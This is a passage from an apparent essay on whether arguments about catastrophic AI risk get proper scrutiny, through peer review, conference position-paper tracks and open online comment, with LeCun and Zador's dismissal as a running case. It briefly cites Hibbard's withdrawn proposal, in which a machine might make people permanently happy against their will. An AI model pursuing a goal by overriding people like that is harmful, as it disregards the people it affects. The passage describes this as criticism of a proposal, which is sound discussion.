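The same list also gives sceptics specific papers to answer. They can no longer say that the case for risk consists of blog posts and films, because there are at least 81 refereed papers on the subject, a few of them critical. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, by McLean, Read and colleagues, had earlier reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on AGI and included 16 articles. It used different criteria, so the two totals do not show how fast the literature has grown.

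Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey came out almost five years before LeCun and Zador wrote about the Terminator. It appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* after comments from two anonymous reviewers, and it has a section on reasons for doing nothing. One reason, from the computer scientist Blay Whitby, is that AI will have no particular motive to act against people, which is close to LeCun and Zador's argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this idea intuitively appealing and answer it with the argument about instrumental goals. They also discuss Whitby's point that the cleverest people have not consistently ended up with the most authority, and the physicist David Deutsch's argument that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the testing of theories. A referee could have sent LeCun and Zador this section and asked what they had to add.

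If the case for risk is as poorly reviewed as the case against it, the public has no reason to defer to either. People would be left unsure how dangerous AI is, which is very different from having "zero concerns".

### Places to publish an argument

A machine learning researcher might object that there was nowhere to submit an argument dismissing catastrophic AI risk. The field's main conferences publish new results, and "people will keep control of AI" is an opinion about the future.

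This was partly true when LeCun and Zador wrote their essay in 2019. Philosophy journals were open to the subject, and AI researchers such as Drew McDermott had published in them, but an engineer might not have thought of submitting to one. In December 2023, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) announced a new track for papers that argue a position at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the leading conferences in the field. NeurIPS now has a similar track.

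ICML's 2026 call says that "controversial topics are welcome" and that reviewers need not agree with a paper's position. The position must be falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives. Every paper must include an "Alternative Views" section that answers at least one serious opposing position, not a straw man.

NeurIPS makes that section optional but expects papers to "invite discussion and refutation". It accepts methods from any discipline, and reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, so a famous author should have no advantage. The subject does not have to be technical, and NeurIPS (2026) gave "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" as an example of a suitable position.

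Suppose LeCun submitted a paper called "Position: AI With Built-in Guardrails Will Stay Under Human Control". To make it falsifiable, he would have to say what sort of failure would prove him wrong. Under "Alternative Views", he would have to answer Byrnes, who argues that nobody knows how to design the part of LeCun's system that sets its goals. He would have more trouble at NeurIPS, which requires authors to ground claims about machine learning systems in technical research, because he had not built his design when he offered it as his solution in 2023. That would be a real obstacle, but somebody who predicted disaster from a system that does not exist would face the same one.

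Conferences do accept position papers that argue for caution. ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" at ICML 2026. Neither conference's rules favour that side.

Formal review takes a few months. For 2026, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May for papers of up to nine pages and promised decisions by 24 September. That is too slow for a response to breaking news, but LeCun and Ng had enough time. LeCun first proposed his specialised defensive AI in 2016, and Ng was still repeating his remark about Mars two years after he first made it.

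Acceptance of a position paper would prove less than acceptance of an ordinary research paper. ICML tells reviewers to judge mainly whether a position is compelling and deserves more attention from researchers, so a reviewer could recommend a paper while thinking its conclusion false. A sceptic whose paper was accepted could claim only that experts had found the argument worth discussing. Critics would at least have a fixed text to cite and attack.

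### What open comment can replace

Peer review is also unreliable. Referees accepted a paper in which van Rooij and colleagues misapplied a theorem about arbitrary data to human behaviour, and a reader, Guerzhoy, caught the mistake after publication. Bareis and colleagues expected the two indexes to guarantee careful argument but were disappointed by what they found. They ask whether journals' pursuit of citations rewards sensational claims. Some of the best criticism in this debate, such as Grace's list of counterarguments, has never been peer reviewed.

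Peer review can be informative even if referees often make mistakes. Suppose half of all claims are sound, and referees pass 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. A claim that passes then has a 67% chance of being sound, up from 50%. If it passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the chance rises to 80%. If it fails the first check, the chance falls to 25%. If nobody submits it, the chance stays at 50%. LeCun's claims about safety have not been submitted, so it would be wrong to treat them as rejected.

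The second check adds that much only if it is independent. As Longino warned, referees who share an assumption tend to miss the same error, so a third or fourth referee from the same group would add little.

Open comment can bring in people from outside that group. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser put their survey, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, online for anyone to criticise for a week before they sent it for review. The published version thanks the two anonymous reviewers, several users of the forum LessWrong and dozens of named readers, more people than most journals would ask to read one article. The named readers include the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that advanced AI would be a major risk, and Vincent Müller, who later wrote the paper with Cannon.

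The quality of such comments varies, though. Under the announcement of the draft, one person asked whether an AI would be inferior if it could think only in probabilities, and another corrected a preposition on somebody else's website. An author who asks for comments online can't choose reviewers who know the subject, as a journal editor can.

Authors sometimes change their minds without an editor requiring it. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed making superintelligent machines safe by training early machines to recognise human happiness, then building what they learned into later ones as an emotional value. Critics pointed out that such a machine could satisfy itself by altering people so that they were always happy, even against their will. Hibbard showed uptake, in Longino's sense, by withdrawing the proposal in a note on his own web page, "The error in my 2001 VisFiles column".

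Open comment can therefore catch many of the mistakes a referee would, and is sometimes better at it. It is less useful to people who cannot follow the technical argument. They see an expert's claim with forty comments below it, some from other experts and some from cranks, and cannot tell which objections are serious, or whether the author ignored an objection because it was foolish or because it was right. An editor who picks the critics and prints the author's answers partly solves this problem.

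A speaker could have a claim reviewed without a journal by writing it down in numbered steps, asking named opponents to criticize it, and publishing their objections alongside the replies. LeCun did part of this in 2022 when he opened his plan for autonomous AI to comments, but Byrnes posted his objection on a different site, where readers of LeCun's paper might not find it.
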